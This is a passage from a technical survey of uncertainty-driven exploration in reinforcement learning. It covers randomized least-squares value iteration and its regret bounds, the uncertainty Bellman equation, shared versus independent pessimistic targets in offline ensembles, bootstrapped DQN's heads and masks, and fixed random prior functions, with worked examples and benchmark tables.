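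RLSVI resembles posterior sampling but doesn't match it exactly. Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, explains that Bayes' rule is undefined for a method that models only values. Unlike a dynamics model, a value function doesn't give the probability of each observed transition, so there is no likelihood with which to update a prior over value functions. Choosing the highest value in the next state also makes the sampled values non-Gaussian after the first backward step.

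Refitting everything before each episode takes too much computation for large problems, so Osband and colleagues propose keeping several ensemble members in parallel. Each member has its own prior draw, its own TD targets, and its own noise, which is stored permanently with each transition. The members learn by small gradient steps, and the agent picks one at random to follow for a whole episode. Bootstrapped DQN applies this scheme to deep networks.

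### What the regret bounds promise

Regret is how much less total reward an agent earns while learning than the best policy would have earned. If regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In the bounds below, H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states possible at each step and A the number of actions.

Osband and colleagues bound RLSVI's average regret over environments drawn from a prior. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution over outcomes, independent for each time step, state and action, with rewards of 0 or 1. Their proof sets RLSVI's noise variance to 3H² and its prior mean to H, the highest possible total reward, so that sampled values tend to be optimistic. The number of episodes needed for near-optimal behaviour then grows in proportion to the number of states, S, whereas estimating all the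 transition probabilities would take on the order of S² samples.

An average can hide failures in hard environments, which Russo notes may be extremely rare under this prior. He therefore proves a bound for every tabular environment with rewards between 0 and 1. His analysis uses larger noise, with a variance that grows with S, H³ and the logarithm of the episode number. He shows that each sampled value function has a substantial chance of being optimistic about the starting state. When it is, the loss in that episode can't exceed the errors in the sampled values along the path the agent takes, and the data from that path shrink those errors.

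Russo conjectured that a careful analysis could remove a factor of S from his bound. Xiong and colleagues later matched the known lower bound for any algorithm, up to logarithmic factors, by using their common random draw, a more refined noise scale and a new way of keeping values within limits.

*Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2020) replaces the table with a linear function of d features. The paper assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the same features, which makes the Q-function of every policy linear too. Extrapolation can produce values outside the possible range, and cutting these off would bias the noise towards pessimism, so the modified algorithm defaults to the highest possible value where the features point in a direction with little data. If the linear assumption is slightly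 wrong, the bound gains a term proportional to the number of steps, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss goes to zero.

| Result | Environments covered | Leading term after K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues (2017) | tabular, on average over a Dirichlet prior | H² √(SAK) |
| Russo | every tabular environment | H³ S^1.5 √(AK) |
| Xiong and colleagues | every tabular environment, for large K | H^1.5 √(SAK) |
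| Zanette and colleagues | linear in d features, with high probability | H^2.5 d² √K |

The terms leave out constants and logarithms, but they show how much the guarantees differ. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, an agent can lose at most 10 per episode. Russo's leading term falls below that maximum only after 20 million episodes, compared with 2,000 for the average-case term and 200 for the term from Xiong and colleagues. Russo's result still distinguishes RLSVI from acting at random, where learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. None of the four results covers deep networks, whose features change during training.

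### Passing back a variance

An agent can also store the uncertainty of each value as a number of its own. The Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the expected value of what follows. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derive a similar equation for variances:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ π(a′|s′) E[P(s′|s, a)] u(s′, a′).

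The sum runs over next states s′ and next actions a′, π is the policy, and E[P] is the posterior mean of the transition probability. The local uncertainty, ν, covers what the agent doesn't know about the current step:

ν(s, a) = var(mean reward) + Q_max² Σ var(P(s′|s, a)) / E[P(s′|s, a)],

where Q_max is the largest value that any Q-function could take. The solution u is never smaller than the posterior variance of the Q-function for the fixed policy π. The proof assumes that the agent can't return to a state within an episode and that mean rewards lie within known limits.

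With discounting, each step back multiplies the variance by γ². In the earlier example, the members' values for state 2 have a variance of 5, and the step from state 1 adds no uncertainty. The equation therefore gives state 1 a variance of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. The standard deviation is 2.01, the same as when each member uses its own targets.

Adding standard deviations along a path overstates the uncertainty about its total reward, so an agent should add variances instead. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that yields one reward, with noise variance σ², and an action that leads through H states whose rewards each have variance σ²/H. After n tries of each, both values have a posterior variance of σ²/n, which the uncertainty Bellman equation gives exactly. Many earlier exploration methods added a bonus proportional to the standard deviation at each state. For the long path, these bonuses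 sum to H × σ/√(Hn), which is √H times the correct standard deviation of σ/√n. With ten states, the agent would have to try the long path ten times as often as the short one before the bonuses were equal.

To explore, the agent adds random noise to each action's mean value in proportion to √u and picks the action with the highest total. It draws this noise separately for each action at each step, so it may move towards a distant goal at one step and turn away at the next. A member of an RLSVI ensemble instead acts on the same value estimates for the whole episode. Even so, in the 2017 experiments, the deep Q-learning agent DQN did better with this method than with occasional random actions on 51 of 57 Atari games.

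The guaranteed bound is often too large to use. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that practical versions therefore set the scale of the uncertainty by a rule of thumb. Zhou and colleagues tightened the local term in 2020, replacing Q_max with the posterior variance of the expected next value. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, then found a local term that makes the solution equal to the posterior variance:

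local uncertainty = Var[V̄(s′)] − E[Var[V(s′)]].

Here V̄ is the posterior mean of the value function. The first variance is over next states drawn from the average dynamics model. The second is the variance within each possible model, using that model's own values, averaged over the posterior. Subtracting it removes the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the true model.

In their toy example, the exact variance is 15.7, while the 2020 bound gives 21.3. Both results can be reproduced with an agent that moves to a valuable state with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.6, and otherwise gets nothing. The valuable state is worth either 50 or 40, and all four combinations are equally likely. The starting state is then worth 35, 30, 28 or 24, with a variance of 15.7. The bound takes the variance due to the unknown probability, 0.0025 × 45² ≈ 5.1, and adds the variance of the valuable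 state, 25, weighted by its average probability of 0.65. But the starting value is the product of the probability and the later value, so the weight on the 25 should be the average of the squared probability, 0.425. The exact equation corrects for this by replacing the 5.1 with a local term of about −0.6 at the starting state. The two equations agree when the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

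The exact equation needs a posterior over dynamics models, and it assumes that learning about transitions in one state gives the agent no information about transitions in another. This assumption is natural for a tabular model, but a neural network generalizes between states. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) extends the result to Q-functions under the same assumptions.

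### When members share a cautious target

Offline agents use ensembles to avoid actions whose value is uncertain. In a common design, the actor-critic, one network learns the policy and others, the critics, learn Q-functions. Many such methods train all the critics on one shared target, computed from a deliberately low combination of their estimates, such as the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared these shared pessimistic targets with independent ones, where each critic learns from a target based on its own estimate and the agent applies pessimism only after training.

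In the four-member example, shared and independent targets give state 1 the same cautious value, which is the mean minus the standard deviation. The cautious value at state 2 is 0.76, so a shared target gives state 1 a value of 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.69. Independent targets give 2.7 − 2.01 = 0.69. The results differ when a network generalizes between transitions.

Theorem 3.1 in their paper analyses this for the very wide networks of the previous section and a fixed policy. Each recorded transition has a starting pair, the state and action in the data, and a next pair, the next state and the action the policy would take there. If X contains the starting pairs, X′ the next pairs and Θ is the neural tangent kernel, the matrix

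C = Θ(X′, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

describes how changes at the starting pairs carry over to the next pairs. Let Q₀ be a member's random function before training, and let Δ = Q₀(X′) − C Q₀(X), which is the part of that function that training on the starting pairs leaves behind. Finally, let M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which passes values back through the data. After many rounds of training, the average estimate at the next pairs is MCR in both methods, where R contains the rewards. The amounts subtracted from it are

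- √E[(MΔ)²] with independent targets
- M √E[Δ²] with shared targets.

The averages are over members, and the squares and roots apply to each entry. With independent targets, training passes each member's deviation back through the transitions before the agent takes a standard deviation. With shared targets, training takes the standard deviation at each transition first and passes that back. Because M can have negative entries, the shared penalty can be negative even though a standard deviation can't, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate.

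Two transitions, a and b, are enough for shared pessimism to raise an estimate. Suppose that lowering the value at the start of b raises the value at the end of a by the same amount, and that C is otherwise zero. The members' leftover deviations are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 at the end of a and 2 at the end of b. With a discount factor of 0.9, shared pessimism lowers the target for b by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which raises the estimate at the end of a by 1.8. The penalty there is only 1, so the pessimistic estimate is 0.8 above the average without pessimism. With independent targets, the spread at the end of a is √(1² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.06, and the pessimistic estimate is below the average by that amount.

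Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily such cases arise. They generated random datasets of five episodes with five steps each, used linear Q-functions, and set the discount factor to 0.5. After they excluded runs in which the values could diverge, 221 of the 1,000 runs gave at least one state and action a bonus instead of a penalty. The problem can therefore arise without a specially constructed dataset, though random data can't show how often it occurs in real tasks.

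Their own algorithm, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), trains separate Q-networks on independent targets, then trains the policy to maximize the mean of their values minus a multiple (usually four or eight) of their standard deviation. An optional extra term lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to those in the data. They found this term useful in environments where small deviations have large effects. It also helped when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, because an ensemble can't evaluate poor actions that are missing from the data.

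The clearest gains came in the antmaze tasks of D4RL, a set of offline benchmarks. A simulated four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze from recordings of other journeys, and it earns a reward only near the goal. The next table gives the 2022 scores for the medium and large mazes, where 100 means reaching the goal every time. The comparison methods are CQL, which lowers the values of actions outside the data, and IQL, which avoids evaluating such actions.

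| Task | CQL | IQL | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium, "play" data | 61.2 | 71.2 | 89.6 |
| medium, "diverse" data | 53.7 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| large, "play" data | 15.8 | 39.6 | 72.6 |
| large, "diverse" data | 14.9 | 47.5 | 71.4 |

MSG's scores use the best settings found for each task, and the other methods' scores come from earlier papers, so we can't tell from the table alone why MSG did better. A more direct test changed only the targets. In the antmaze tasks, both forms of shared target failed completely with either 4 or 64 members. On simpler walking and running tasks, a shared minimum over 4 members matched MSG, but with 64 members its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. A shared target of the mean minus the standard deviation, with 4 members, did worse than a single network.

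Shared targets are still used. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two critics, and slowly updated copies that supply the targets, as standard in offline actor-critic methods. *GEM* (2026) trains every ensemble member on the same target and uses the minimum of their estimates as its cautious estimate. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025) compares two targets, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. Both targets merge the members' estimates into one number.

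This practice doesn't contradict the theorem, which still holds under its assumptions. But the evidence that independence matters on benchmarks comes mainly from the 2022 experiments. Many current methods also use their critics for the more limited purpose of counteracting Q-learning's bias towards overestimated actions. Taking the lower of two estimates does this even if the gap between them is a poor measure of uncertainty. For methods with so few critics, the 2022 results give designers little reason to change their targets on tasks like walking and running.

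## How does bootstrapped DQN use its heads to explore?

Bootstrapped DQN extends RLSVI's parallel ensemble members to deep networks. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) showed that the method explores deeply in small test problems and learns faster than DQN on Atari games. It also found that the statistical bootstrap in the method's name made little difference to the results.

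### One network with ten heads

DQN learns a Q-function from images of the screen. It stores recent transitions in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches from it. It computes TD targets with a target network, a copy of the Q-network that is updated only every 10,000 steps, so that the targets stay fixed between updates.

Bootstrapped DQN splits the last layers of this network into K branches, called heads. The heads share the lower layers, which process the image, and each head uses the output of those layers to compute its own estimate of the Q-function.

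1. At the start of an episode, pick one of the K heads, each with equal probability.
2. At every step, take the action that this head values most, until the episode ends.
3. Store each new transition in the replay buffer with a mask, which is a list of K numbers, one for each head. In the simplest version, each number is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
4. Every few steps, draw a batch of transitions from the buffer. Move each head towards a TD target computed from its own target network, and multiply the size of the move by the head's number in the mask. A head with a 0 never learns from that transition.

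The masks replace resampling, which would require the complete dataset in advance. In a large resample, the number of copies of each transition follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so masks drawn from that distribution would approximate the statistical bootstrap while the data are still arriving. Exponentially distributed masks would approximate Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap. Osband and colleagues used masks of zeros and ones, and kept the same mask for a whole episode.

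Sharing the lower layers saves computation, and with ten heads the agent took less than 20% longer to run than DQN. But these layers receive updates from all the heads, which effectively raises their learning rate. In some games, this made the agent settle too early on a mediocre policy. Dividing the updates by the number of heads gave the best final scores but slowed early learning.

### Why the agent keeps the same head

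Suppose the warehouse robot must go forward ten times in a row to see the end of a passage, and a single turn back leaves too little time to try again. Five of its ten heads assign a high value to the end of the passage, so the robot goes forward at every step when it follows one of them. It turns back when it follows any of the other five. If the robot follows one randomly chosen head per episode, it reaches the end in half of its episodes. If it draws a new head at every step, it must draw one of the first five heads ten times in a row, which happens in about one episode out of 1,000.

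Choosing each action by majority vote among the heads can be even worse. If only four of the ten heads estimate a higher value for going forward than for turning back, the robot turns back every time.

Sampling values is an older idea than bootstrapped DQN. In their RLSVI paper, Osband and colleagues credit a 1998 method by Dearden and others, but note that it drew new values at every step and so didn't explore deeply.

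### The chain

Osband and colleagues tested these alternatives on a row of N states. The agent starts next to the left end, which gives a small reward, while the right end gives a much larger one. An episode lasts N + 9 steps, and the highest possible total reward is 10. An agent passes the test once it has completed 100 episodes with that total.

"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" compares bootstrapped DQN with three other agents. The first is DQN with ε-greedy exploration, which acts at random on a small fraction of steps. The other two train their heads the same way as bootstrapped DQN but choose actions differently. One follows a newly drawn head at every step, and the other follows the majority vote of its heads.

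Without deep exploration, an agent needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average to pass. The exponential term is for reaching the right end the first time, and the 99 is for the remaining successes. The bound is 611 episodes for 20 states and over 16,000 for 25. Each agent had 2,000 episodes, and only bootstrapped DQN still learned on long chains. The results are medians of three runs, but the differences were large. Because the four agents differed mainly in how they chose actions, their results are the clearest evidence that following one head per episode produces deep exploration.

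Suppose the agent has reached state 12 of a long chain but has never gone right from there. If a single head happens to overvalue that untried action, its own TD targets pass the high value back to the start of the chain. The next time the agent picks that head, it goes to state 12 and tries the action. The same process can then repeat at state 13, so no head needs to value "right" most highly in every state from the start. The probability of that shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain.

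In a harder version, moving right succeeded only half the time. Bootstrapped DQN did about as well as posterior sampling, even though the posterior-sampling agent received the states as a table and bootstrapped DQN had to learn from pixels.

### Forty-nine Atari games

Many Atari games reward small steps towards the goal, so random actions often explore well enough. Osband and colleagues trained bootstrapped DQN with ten heads on 49 Atari games, for 200 million frames each. It reached human-level scores about 30% sooner on average than DQN.

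Bootstrapped DQN's advantage over DQN was mostly in learning speed. In the paper's table of best scores, each method leads in 24 games, and they tie in Pong. On a measure of the reward collected during the first 20 million frames of 14 games, DQN scored 0.35 and bootstrapped DQN scored 0.41. A version of bootstrapped DQN that didn't divide the updates to the shared layers by K scored 0.62. Much of that larger gain may come from faster learning in those layers rather than from better exploration.

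In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must complete a long series of moves before earning any points. Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN earned nothing in 200 million. But bootstrapped DQN failed to learn from this success, and its best evaluation score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human player. Osband and colleagues suggest that a better method for choosing which transitions to replay might help. Without one, the agent may rarely train on the rewards it finds.

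### The masks that made no difference

Osband and colleagues expected the masks to matter because resampling had been essential in their regression experiments. In Atari, however, the agent performed about equally well for every value of p they tried, so they set p to 1 to save computation. Every head then trains on every transition, which means the data are no longer bootstrapped. Later researchers made the same choice. For example, *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) uses disagreement between heads to decide when to ask an expert for help, but trains all the heads on the same data.

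Osband and colleagues called the result strange and offered several explanations. The heads start from different random weights, so they can generalize differently even where they agree on the data. Each head also has its own target network, so a small initial difference can grow as the heads learn from different targets. Atari games are deterministic, so a recorded transition is always correct and has no noise that resampling could reveal. Finally, DQN learns so slowly that even heads with different masks would end up with much the same data.

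Determinism affects whether the heads need masks to approximate a posterior. Suppose an agent has tried an action twice and received 1 the first time and 0 the second. If all the heads fit both results, they all value the action at 0.5 and no longer disagree, although two tries reveal little about the true average. If each head instead trains on each result with probability p = 0.5, on average a quarter of the heads see only the 1, a quarter only the 0, a quarter both and a quarter neither, so disagreement remains. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to learn the reward, and a posterior would be uncertain only about what the agent hasn't tried. Different starting weights can represent this uncertainty without masks.

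However, the amount of uncertainty that the random weights represent is largely accidental. It depends on the architecture and the scale of the weights, which designers usually choose to make training work rather than to express a belief. In the 2018 regression example, the uncertainty was close to zero even far from the data. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that random weights won't always be enough and that some problems may need an explicit prior, such as artificial data. Giving each head a fixed random prior function is another way to supply one.

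Masks can't replace a prior either. In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) tested an agent that trains one network before each episode on randomly weighted transitions, as in the Bayesian bootstrap. On a 20-by-20 version of the boat and chest grid from the previous section, the agent never found the treasure in ten runs of 10,000 episodes each. Until the agent reaches the chest, every transition it records has a reward of zero or slightly less, and reweighting those transitions gives it no evidence that the chest holds treasure.

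Exploration can work without an exact posterior. Based on theory for linear models, Osband and colleagues expect the method to work if the heads are at least as spread out as the correct posterior. Too much spread means the agent needs more episodes to learn, but too little can stop it from ever trying the best action. Success on Atari with p = 1 therefore suggests that the heads usefully vary the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that they disagree by the right amount, especially in environments with random outcomes.

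### The curse of diversity

The most serious objection to this kind of exploration is that the heads learn poorly from each other's data. With ten heads, each collects only a tenth of the data it trains on. Suppose one head overestimates the value of a jump that leads to a fall. If it trained alone, it would soon make the jump and correct its estimate. In the ensemble, it controls only one episode in ten, and the other heads may rarely jump there, so the error can last much longer, as it would in offline learning.

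Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on 55 Atari games in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. They trained bootstrapped DQN with ten separate networks and no masks, and compared it with Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimated values, trained alone on the same amount of data. After training, they evaluated the ensemble both by majority vote and by following a random member for each episode.

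In most games, the individual members did worse than the agent trained alone. The vote often made up for this loss, but in most of the games where it beat Double DQN, the individual members were significantly worse than Double DQN. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit in those games came from voting rather than exploration. This also weakens the evidence from the 2016 Atari experiments, because Osband and colleagues used the majority vote for evaluation too. The same objection doesn't apply to the chain experiment, because the agent that followed the vote during training failed there.

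To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on exactly the same batches of data. One agent controlled 90% of the episodes and the other controlled 10%, the share each member of a ten-member ensemble controls. The agent with the smaller share did much worse. This gap was about as large as the one between Double DQN and the individual ensemble members, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games.

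Ensemble members still did better than the agent that controlled 10% of the episodes. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that a diverse ensemble's wider range of experience probably helps, but not enough to offset the difficulty of learning from it.

They found the same pattern in three of four MuJoCo tasks, which involve controlling simulated robots. They then tried several simple remedies.

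| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger replay buffer | helps in two of the four robot tasks, but rarely in Atari |
| Fewer members, or more shared layers | individual members improve, but voting helps less |
| At least half of each member's training data from its own episodes | no improvement |
| New member at every step | no improvement, since each member still collects a tenth of the data |

The second row applies to the original design, in which the heads shared the image-processing layers. Lin and colleagues used separate networks by default, so their main results probably overstate the problem for the 2016 agent. When they shared these layers, individual members did better, but the majority vote did not improve.

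Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL) is meant to help ensemble members learn from each other's data. It keeps the networks separate but gives each one extra outputs. In an ensemble of ten, each network has one output for its own Q-function and nine that learn to predict the other members' Q-functions. The agent never uses the extra outputs to choose actions, but training them pushes the network towards features that are useful for many policies.

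CERL adds at most 5% to the number of weights in the Atari networks. In both Atari and the robot tasks, it reduced the gap between individual members and agents trained alone. In Humanoid, a walking task, the gap fell from about 3,000 points to about 500. CERL also performed best overall when Lin and colleagues combined the members' policies. Adding a similar number of weights without the extra predictions had almost no effect.

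### Ensembles and exploration in 2025 and 2026

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* describes deep ensembles as a dominant tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty, but few agents explore by following one member at a time. Most ensemble methods in a table from the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) combine the members' estimates, for example by taking their mean or minimum.

Many designers now use ensembles to stabilize value estimates. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five large Q-networks on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. The agent averaged the five networks to compute TD targets and choose actions. Its overall score was 0.96, where 1 is average human performance, compared with 0.84 for one such network and 0.72 for a single network about as large as all five together. The ensemble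 took about eight times as much computation as one ordinary network. These games don't require advanced exploration, so the result is weak evidence on whether following separate members would help on harder ones. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also averages its value networks, 16 in this case, to choose actions, and explores only through random moves.

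In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) note that most researchers still use simple methods such as ε-greedy. They suggest this is partly because bootstrapped DQN is awkward to adopt, since it requires rebuilding the learning algorithm around an ensemble and deciding how often to switch members.

Wahab and colleagues' alternative adds an exploration bonus to an ordinary agent. The agent draws several fixed random functions f(s, a) and, for each one, trains a network to predict discounted sums of the artificial reward f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′). Along any path, all the terms except the first cancel, so the correct prediction is f(s, a). The agent can therefore calculate each network's error exactly, and it uses the largest error as the bonus. Untried actions tend to have large errors, so they get large bonuses before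 the agent first tries them. Wahab and colleagues report better results than bootstrapped DQN on several standard exploration problems, using about twice as much computation per step as Double DQN.

Vashishtha's full method also needs only one network for acting. Before each episode, it trains the network on a random mixture of real transitions and invented ones with random rewards. On the 20-by-20 grid, it learned the best policy in about 600 episodes, while bootstrapped DQN with 20 heads and prior functions took about 5,200. The tests favoured Vashishtha's method because the chest always held treasure and the invented rewards were always positive. The method also needs a way to generate plausible states, which is easy on a grid but much harder for images.

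Ensembles of policies can widen exploration even when an agent learns in tens of thousands of simulations at once. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that too much diversity can make training less stable and the collected data less useful. Its method limits how much the policies can differ and outperforms several strong baselines, including on tasks where a robot hand manipulates objects.

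*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the disagreement to decide which stored transitions an agent should train on more often, rather than to choose actions. This might help in cases like Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent found the key but didn't learn how to reach it again.

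## Why give each member a fixed random prior?

Suppose the warehouse robot has made a hundred trips without earning a reward. Every transition in its replay buffer has a reward of zero, and so does every transition in any resample of the buffer. A network can fit this data by predicting zero everywhere, including places the robot has never been. If every ensemble member does this, none predicts a higher value for trying a new door than for approaching a familiar wall. If moving also carries a small penalty, every member assigns the highest value to standing still, and the robot stops collecting the data that could change its estimates.

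Different starting weights don't reliably prevent this, as the regression example from 2018 showed. Osband and colleagues concluded that an agent without rewards needs some drive that doesn't come from its observations. They call this drive a "prior" effect and leave open whether it is Bayesian in any philosophical sense. They supplied it by giving each member a prior function, a fixed, untrained random network whose output is added to the member's own.

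### A trainable part and a fixed part

Member k estimates the Q-function as

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a),

where f_k is a trainable network, p_k is the prior function and β sets its scale. The rest of the algorithm is close to bootstrapped DQN.

1. For each member, draw random starting weights for f_k and, separately, random weights for p_k. The weights of p_k never change.
2. Store each new transition in each member's own buffer with probability one half.
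3. Train f_k so that the whole sum, f_k + βp_k, fits the member's TD targets. The targets use the same sum, with an older copy of f_k.
4. Follow one randomly chosen member for each episode.

Where there is plenty of data, f_k learns to cancel the prior and the members agree. Elsewhere, the prior can still affect the predictions. For example, let x be the distance along a passage, and suppose the agent has observed a value of 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1. The trainable part is a straight line, β is 1, and four members have the priors −2x², −x², x² and 2x². The member with the prior x² fits both observations by learning the line −x, so its prediction is x² − x.

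| Prior | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2x² | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −4 | −12 |
| −x² | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| x² | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2x² | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Without priors, all four members would predict 0 everywhere. The scale β multiplies every number in the table. If going to x = 2 carries a penalty of 0.5, two members predict a value there that outweighs the penalty when β is 1. Only one does when β is 0.2. None does when β is 0.1, so the agent never goes there. A large β makes exploration more likely, but training takes longer to cancel the prior in places the agent has visited.

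The shape of the prior also matters. If a member's prior were 3x, the line −3x would cancel it everywhere, and the member would predict zero along the whole passage. A prior function produces disagreement only where fitting the data doesn't lead the trainable network to cancel it.

Priors that average zero across members still make the agent optimistic, because TD targets use the value of the best action. Suppose an unvisited state has two actions, and a member's prior gives each a value of 1 or −1 with equal probability. The better action is worth 1 in three cases out of four, so the state's average value is 0.5. TD targets pass this value back to states the agent has already visited. Wahab and colleagues note that training networks only to match random functions, without TD targets, would probably make the uncertainty disappear too quickly for deep exploration.

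### Three tests with rare rewards

Osband and colleagues' main experiment in 2018 used the boat's N-by-N grid, with N from 5 to 60 and treasure always in the chest. Moving right all the way earned 0.99 after movement penalties, and every other policy earned zero or less. They compared three ensembles of 20 small networks, with five runs each and up to 500,000 episodes per run. One used resampling alone, one added a penalty on the distance between each network's weights and their starting values, and one added prior functions.

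All three ensembles learned much faster than ε-greedy exploration, but only the one with prior functions still learned on large grids. That ensemble's learning time grew roughly as N³, whereas the time for random exploration grows at least as fast as 2ᴺ. Agents based on dropout or on learned noise in the weights also failed to scale. A bonus for rarely visited states did much worse than prior functions, even when it was tuned and used exact visit counts.

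A table can store every state of the grid, so the next test used cartpole swing-up, where positions and speeds vary continuously. A pole hangs from a cart, and the agent must swing it up by moving the cart. The agent earns a reward only while the pole is nearly upright and still and the cart is close to the centre, and it loses 0.1 for every movement of the cart. An agent that hasn't yet balanced the pole therefore does best by not moving the cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward. The agents that failed included D4PG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, and the same ensemble without priors.

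For Montezuma's Revenge, Osband and colleagues added an ensemble with shared image-processing layers to a large distributed DQN agent. They report that the prior functions could be critical to successful exploration. Because they averaged only three runs per prior scale, this result is weaker evidence than the grid experiment, where learning times differed greatly across many problem sizes.

### Why penalizing the weights worked less well

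In linear regression, using a penalty to pull the weights towards a random draw is equivalent to adding a fixed random function (Lemma 3). According to Osband and colleagues, either method also restores the missing uncertainty in their one-dimensional example with small neural networks. On the grid, however, the weight penalty helped little or not at all, whatever its strength.

One hypothesis is that a network has so many weights and so few outputs that its predictions can change a lot while its weights stay close to where they started. For instance, training moves each weight of a very wide network only slightly, yet the network can still fit its data. A penalty on weight changes may therefore do little to preserve the random predictions that make the agent explore. Adding a fixed random function to the network's output sets those predictions directly.

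The starting weights also have to be small enough to keep training stable, yet large enough, as a prior, to offset the reward lost by exploring. A separate prior function allows a different size for each purpose. In the grid experiments, Osband and colleagues multiplied the prior functions by 10, while the penalty pulled the weights towards values of the usual starting size, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from adding a function and how much from making it larger.

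### An arbitrary belief

A random neural network is an arbitrary prior for the value of untried actions. This matters if the ensemble's spread is meant to be a calibrated posterior, because changing the prior's architecture or scale would change the spread where there are no data. For exploration, the prior only has to make some members assign high values to untried actions, and data from trying those actions then correct the estimates. Osband and colleagues left open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning, and did not test any that encode knowledge of the task.

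Researchers usually find the scale β by trial and error. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) tested seven values between 0 and 100 in its experiments with bootstrapped DQN. On cartpole, Osband and colleagues found that the agent ended up staying still when β was too small and learned more slowly when it was large. Searching for a good β requires many training runs, which are easy in simulation but difficult on a real robot.

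*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) sets the prior's scale automatically. After the agent acts at random for 100 steps, the method rescales the prior to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the observations collected. This removes differences in scale due to the architecture or the size of the inputs, but it doesn't adapt the prior to the rewards. A prior with a variance of 1 is very large if the best possible return is 0.01, and almost useless if exploring incurs a penalty of 50.

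The shape of the usual prior is also questionable. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that the random networks they tested as priors were nearly linear across the range of their regression data. An ensemble lost its spread between separate clusters of data whether or not it used these priors. The trainable network can easily cancel a nearly linear function, like the prior 3x in the passage example.

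Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead built each prior from random cosine waves and chose a lengthscale, which controls how quickly the function varies. Uncertainty then grew with distance from the data. The test favoured this prior because the true function came from a Gaussian process, which the prior approximates. The lengthscale is another setting to choose, and the method assumes that the distance between two inputs shows how similar they are, which is reasonable for the angle of a pole but a poor assumption for raw images.

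Vashishtha uses invented transitions instead of random functions as the prior, which makes it easier to express knowledge about rewards and movements. With them, the agent solved the grid up to N = 50, and its learning time grew roughly as N^1.45. Part of the improvement over N³ may come from task knowledge encoded in the prior.

### What later tests isolate

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) included the grid in bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tests. With N from 10 to 50 and 10,000 episodes per run, bootstrapped DQN scaled well, while ordinary DQN and an actor-critic agent did not. But the bootstrapped DQN had prior functions, as did both ensemble agents in the bsuite tests of *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020). These results support combining an ensemble with priors, but they can't show how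 much the priors contribute.

To separate the effects of priors and resampling, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, compared ensembles with random starting weights alone, with added priors, and with both priors and resampling. They scored marginal predictions, which concern one input at a time, and joint predictions, which concern several together. The difference matters for exploration because only joint predictions show whether one observation would reveal something about another. For example, a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed has a 1/2 chance of heads on each flip, just like a fair coin, but its chance of two heads in a row is 1/2 rather than 1/4.

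On artificial classification problems and CIFAR-10 photographs, prior functions clearly improved joint predictions but hardly changed marginal predictions. A benchmark that scores one prediction at a time could therefore fail to show their benefit. Resampling added little to well-tuned priors unless some parts of the data were much noisier than others. This fits the Atari result that masks made no difference, since those games were deterministic.

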